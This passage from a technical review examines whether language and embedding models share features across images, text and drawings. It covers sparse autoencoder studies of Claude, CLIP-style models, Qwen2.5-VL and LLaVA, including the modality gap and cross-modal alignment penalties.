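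The feature's name also fits its strong activity better than its weak activity. Claude 3 Opus rated how well about 1,000 text examples matched the name. The examples with the strongest activations matched closely, while those with weaker activations included text about other bridges and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong forum post, objects that the feature is usually active on text unrelated to the bridge. Both observations can be true if weak activity is much more common than strong activity. A weak response to a photograph would then be little evidence of what it shows.

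The paper shows responses to images for only six features. Three of these represent brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure, and two are related to safety. Of those two, the feature for insecure code responds to images of people bypassing security measures, and the one for software backdoors responds to hidden cameras and jewellery with a concealed USB drive. About 15 million features across the three dictionaries were active at least once in a sample of ten million tokens, so six chosen examples aren't enough to show how common such features are. Anthropic's summary for general readers still describes Sonnet's features for people, cities and other entities as multimodal without qualification.

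### Faces made of text

Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Visual Features Across Modalities*, looked for shared features in drawings made of text. ASCII art arranges typed characters into a picture, and SVG code lists shapes with their positions and colours. A language model reads both as ordinary tokens, so no image encoder or adapter could have placed the drawings' representations near those of the matching words.

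With SAEs trained on a middle layer, the researchers found a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages. It also responds to the "@" signs used as eyes in an ASCII face and the circles used as eyes in an SVG face. The researchers removed all comments and descriptions from the drawings, so the model had to infer what the shapes represented.

An "@" activates the feature only after lines that begin to form a face, and an SVG circle activates it only after a larger circle for the head. When the researchers moved the code for the eyes above the code for the head, the feature stopped responding. In a human artist's drawing of a dog, the code for the nose came before the code for the eyes, and no nose feature responded in Claude Sonnet 4.5 until the researchers moved the nose code after the eye code. The model reads the code in order, so it can interpret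 a shape only from what it has already read.

The researchers also asked a base version of Sonnet 4.5, which lacks the later training that makes it an assistant, to write an SVG face similar to a smiling example. Steering against a "say smile" feature, which they had identified from ordinary sentences, turned the smile into a frown, and weaker steering produced a straight mouth. Steering against the same feature also turned an ASCII smile into a frown. Because a feature found in prose changed the coordinates of a drawn curve, the result supports the claim that the model uses some of the same components for prose and drawings.

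Features that promote a word such as "smile" worked better for steering than features that respond to the concept in the input. Recognising a smile and drawing one may therefore depend partly on different features. Anthropic presents the note as preliminary, and the note includes examples but no count.

### The modality gap

Several of the 2026 studies use joint embedding models, which are built differently from Sonnet. CLIP, for example, has one network for images and another for text. Each network turns its whole input into a single vector, called an embedding, and training makes an image's embedding more similar to its own caption's than to other captions'. The two networks interact only through this comparison, whereas a language model that receives images passes image patches and words through the same layers.

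Results from CLIP's embeddings concern the outputs of two networks rather than the middle layers of a single network. CLIP's spider neuron is a different case because it belongs to the image network, which received even the word "spider" as a picture.

In joint embedding models, images and captions occupy separate regions, a separation known as the modality gap. An invented example with three numbers per embedding shows how the gap can coexist with good matching:

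| Input | Dog | Cat | Type of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Photograph of a cat | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Caption "a dog" | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Caption "a cat" | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The dog photograph has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the cat photograph, 0 with "a dog" and −0.5 with "a cat". It is therefore closer to the cat photograph than to its own caption, though it still matches that caption better than "a cat". CLIP's training compares photographs only with captions, never with each other, so it does little to close the gap between photographs and captions. Without the third number in each vector, a photograph and its caption would have identical vectors.

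### How one concept becomes two features

Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, cite an earlier study by Papadimitriou and colleagues in which most SAE features from ordinary CLIP responded only to images or only to text. This doesn't have to mean that CLIP lacks shared concepts. An SAE with four features can reconstruct the invented embeddings perfectly in two ways:

| Dictionary | Features | Active on each input |
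|---|---|---|
| Split | photographed dog, written dog, photographed cat, written cat | one |
| Shared | dog, cat, photograph, caption | two |

Ordinary SAE training favors the split dictionary because it is sparser. If all feature directions have length 1, the total activity per input is 1.41 in the split dictionary and 2 in the shared one. The usual training objective does not reward the SAE for describing a photograph and its caption with the same feature.

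A smaller dictionary doesn't reliably fix this. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified SAE that a dictionary with too few features merges directions that are close together, whether or not they represent the same concept. In the example, an SAE with only two features, one active per input, would use one feature for both photographs and the other for both captions, rather than one for each photograph and its caption.

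Lee and colleagues trained separate sparse autoencoders on the image and caption embeddings of four models (CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2). They looked for image and caption features that were active on the same image–caption pairs, and measured how far apart the directions of these features were. Even when the activity of two features had a correlation of at least 0.8, their directions usually differed.

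Another test used human labels for 65 kinds of object in COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. For each kind, the researchers found the image feature and the caption feature that best identified it. The average cosine distance between the two was 0.511 (a cosine similarity of 0.489), which corresponds to an angle of about 61 degrees. Unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually close to 90 degrees apart, so the image and caption directions are related but far from identical.

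Some of this distance could arise because two SAEs learn different features even from the same data. But the researchers found that image and caption features were further apart than matching features from two SAEs trained on the same type of input. A fixed offset like the third number in the example probably can't explain all of the distance either, because each SAE has its own constant vector, which could absorb such an offset.

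The researchers used these separate dictionaries to match images with captions in one CLIP model. They paired each image feature with the caption feature whose activity was most similar overall, without changing either feature's direction. The correct caption then ranked first for 16.0% of images, compared with 6.1% for a single SAE trained on both images and captions. Much as with the separately trained Goldfish models, concepts can correspond closely even when their directions differ. The pairing relied on matched images and captions, so it doesn't show that a later component could use both directions.

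### When a penalty creates shared features

Another approach is to change the SAE's training so that it prefers shared features. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, start from the assumption that a truly shared feature has the same average squared activity on images as on captions:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f_k(\text{image})^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[f_k(\text{caption})^2\right]$$

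They call this the Iso-Energy Assumption. To encourage it, they add a term to the SAE's loss that rewards similar feature activity on each image and its caption. If $z_n^{\text{img}}$ and $z_n^{\text{txt}}$ list the features' activities on the $n$-th of $b$ pairs, scaled to length 1, the new loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} - \frac{\beta}{b}\sum_{n=1}^{b} z_n^{\text{img}} \cdot z_n^{\text{txt}}$$

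In the invented example, a photograph and its caption share no active features under the split dictionary, so their product is 0. Under the shared dictionary, it is 0.5. The extra term therefore favours the shared dictionary. A penalty can reveal shared structure in this case because both dictionaries reconstruct the data equally well. However, the term is more demanding than the assumption, since it compares the features pair by pair and not just on average.

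Dhimoïla and colleagues used artificial data with known features to test whether the penalty creates false shared features. When the shared concepts had identical directions for both types of input, which is the case the penalty was designed for, it raised the accuracy of the recovered activity patterns from 0.29 to only 0.52, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the directions differed, the accuracy was about 0.82 with or without the penalty. This is good evidence that a weak penalty doesn't force different directions together.

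They then trained dictionaries with and without the penalty on a million embeddings from each of six models. To calculate the alignment ratio in the table below, they divided the part of image–caption similarity that comes from shared features by the part that comes from features for one type of input. They also removed the features for one type and measured how much worse the embeddings became at finding the right match. The ordinary SAE's result comes first in each cell:

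| Model | Variance explained | Alignment ratio | Loss of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.859 / 0.837 | 0.33 / 4.23 | 0.224 / 0.125 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.793 / 0.787 | 1.57 / 4.09 | 0.039 / 0.021 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.754 / 0.742 | 4.07 / 16.02 | 0.037 / 0.018 |
| OpenCLIP-L | 0.755 / 0.747 | 8.74 / 16.58 | 0.001 / 0.000 |
| SigLIP | 0.788 / 0.784 | 1.37 / 2.18 | 0.023 / 0.006 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.884 / 0.885 | 0.71 / 1.48 | 0.007 / −0.006 |

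The penalty barely affected reconstruction but raised the alignment ratio in every model. The paper describes the increase as more than tenfold, which is true only of the smaller CLIP model. In four of the six models, shared features already accounted for most of the alignment in the ordinary dictionary.

With the penalty, most features responded to both images and captions. A few very active features responded to only one type and accounted for most of the modality gap, like "photograph" and "caption" in the invented example. Removing all the features that responded to only one type nearly closed the gap and hardly affected matching in five of the models. This is better evidence for the shared dictionary than its alignment ratio, because the penalty directly rewards alignment. In the smaller CLIP model, matching fell by 0.125, which suggests that some of the removed features also carried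 shared information.

In another experiment, the researchers added a text instruction to an image embedding. For example, adding "is not red but blue" to an image of a ruby should retrieve an image of a sapphire. In all six models, adding only the instruction's shared features produced a result more like a real image embedding than adding the whole instruction did. In the ruby example, only the shared features retrieved the sapphire.

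A stronger penalty can create shared features. Lee and colleagues analysed a single concept whose image and caption directions have a cosine similarity of $\rho$. With the same kind of penalty, the best SAE keeps the two directions separate until the penalty's weight exceeds

$$\lambda^\star = \frac{2(1-\rho)}{1+\rho}$$

Above this threshold, it replaces them with a single direction halfway between them and loses a share $(1-\rho)/2$ of each vector's squared length. At the average $\rho$ for the COCO objects, 0.489, the threshold is about 0.69 and the loss is about 26%. In tests on artificial data whose directions were a cosine distance of 0.5 apart, increasing the weight improved the features' alignment but reduced their accuracy.

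The two papers' results conflict less than they seem to. Dhimoïla and colleagues used a weight of about 0.0001, although the scales aren't directly comparable. The proof by Lee and colleagues also covers an SAE with one concept and only one active feature per input, so it excludes a dictionary in which "photograph" and "caption" features are used for every concept. If one offset separates all images from all captions, such a dictionary can share concepts without many more features or a worse reconstruction. If each concept has its own offset, sharing requires one or the other.

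A good reconstruction can't establish which dictionary the model uses, as the invented example shows. A useful control would be to train with the same penalty on randomly paired images and captions. Any shared features that still appeared would come from the penalty or from something common to most images and captions.

Training can also create shared features in the model itself. Qin and colleagues trained a version of CLIP with 55,296 output dimensions whose values can't be negative. About 260 of them (0.47%) are active on a given input. A dimension that is active only on images adds nothing to the similarity between an image and its caption, so training does little to encourage such dimensions. Most dimensions responded to both images and text after 1% of the training, and for most of them, the words and images that activated them most strongly had related meanings.

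The concepts still changed during training. One dimension responded first to goatees, then to the actor Ryan Gosling and finally to David Beckham. The finished model classified images about as well as an ordinary CLIP model trained for comparison, so sharing doesn't have to reduce performance. Ordinary CLIP may not have the same features, though, because the researchers changed the model as well as the method of describing it.

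### Dictionaries for language models that receive images

Counts from models that process images and text in the same layers are more relevant to Templeton and colleagues' finding. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) trained SAEs at four depths of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 28-layer model from Alibaba. For each feature, they collected the image regions and text that activated it most strongly. Other models then summarised what the image regions had in common and what the text had in common, and judged whether the two summaries matched.

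The table gives the results for ordinary SAEs. The percentages are shares of the features for which the models could find a meaning, and the third column is calculated from the paper's figures:

| Layer | Respond to both | Same meaning in both | Images only | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (18% of depth) | 77.2% | 23% | 17.8% | 5.0% |
| 10 (36%) | 77.0% | 25% | 18.5% | 4.5% |
| 15 (54%) | 68.1% | 22% | 27.2% | 4.7% |
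| 20 (71%) | 65.6% | 20% | 27.2% | 7.2% |

Most features responded to both images and text, but only about a third of these had a similar meaning in both. One feature with a similar meaning responds to dogs in photographs and to words such as "puppy". Another feature, from a modified dictionary, responds to pugs in images but to the word "umpire" in text. Counting every feature that responds to both would therefore greatly overstate the number of shared concepts.

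The share with the same meaning was highest at layer 10, but the differences between layers are small, and four layers are too few to locate a peak exactly. The results also depend on the judge's standards. Applying the same procedure to randomly paired summaries would show how often it finds agreement by chance.

The result also depends on the dictionary. In the modified version, Liao and colleagues encouraged each feature to respond to one coherent region of an image. At layer 15, 40% of its features responded to both images and text, down from 68% in the original, and 14% had the same meaning in both, down from 22%. Both dictionaries explained over 99% of the variance in the same model's hidden states.

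*Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about features that respond to two types of input. It studies a 24-layer model that turns text into speech tokens. At the input to the first layer, 42.6% of features already responded to both text and speech, so these features can't reflect concepts computed by the layers. The share was still 40.9% at layer 14 but only 4.1% at layer 20, where most features responded to speech. As in translation, the later layers seem to become specific to the kind of output the model produces.

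Other evidence suggests that images become more like text after the early layers. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) takes SAEs trained on a text-only language model and trains them further on a version of the model that receives images. The features' directions barely changed at any layer when this further training used only text tokens. With image tokens included, they changed considerably in the early layers but less in later ones. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) attributes such changes to image tokens pulling the features towards the adapter's output. The large early changes are consistent with the poor reconstructions of image patches in Gemma's early layers, and they mean that a text-only dictionary might miss image features there.

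Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, found far fewer shared features in LLaVA-NeXT-8B, a newer version of LLaVA. They studied the first 5,000 of about 131,000 features at layer 24 of 32. A larger model proposed one description of a feature from the images that activated it most strongly and another from the text. A feature counted as multimodal if the two descriptions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 according to both CLIP and a similar model, ALIGN. Of the features with a description, 2,291 were textual, 470 were visual and 132 (4.6%) were multimodal.

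The count depended heavily on the threshold. Only 249 features had both an image and a text description. Of these, 223 passed at a threshold of 0.7, 132 at 0.8 and 23 at 0.9. Even at the most lenient threshold, only about 8% of the described features would be multimodal, well below the share in Qwen. The two studies used different models, depths, data and ways of deciding what a feature means, so we can't attribute the difference to the models alone.

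Lanza and colleagues also steered the model with one feature of each kind while it wrote a story about a person. The multimodal feature seemed to change the story most, especially when the prompt included an image. They tested only three features, each held at about 20 times the average activity, so the difference could easily reflect which features they chose rather than a general advantage of multimodal features.
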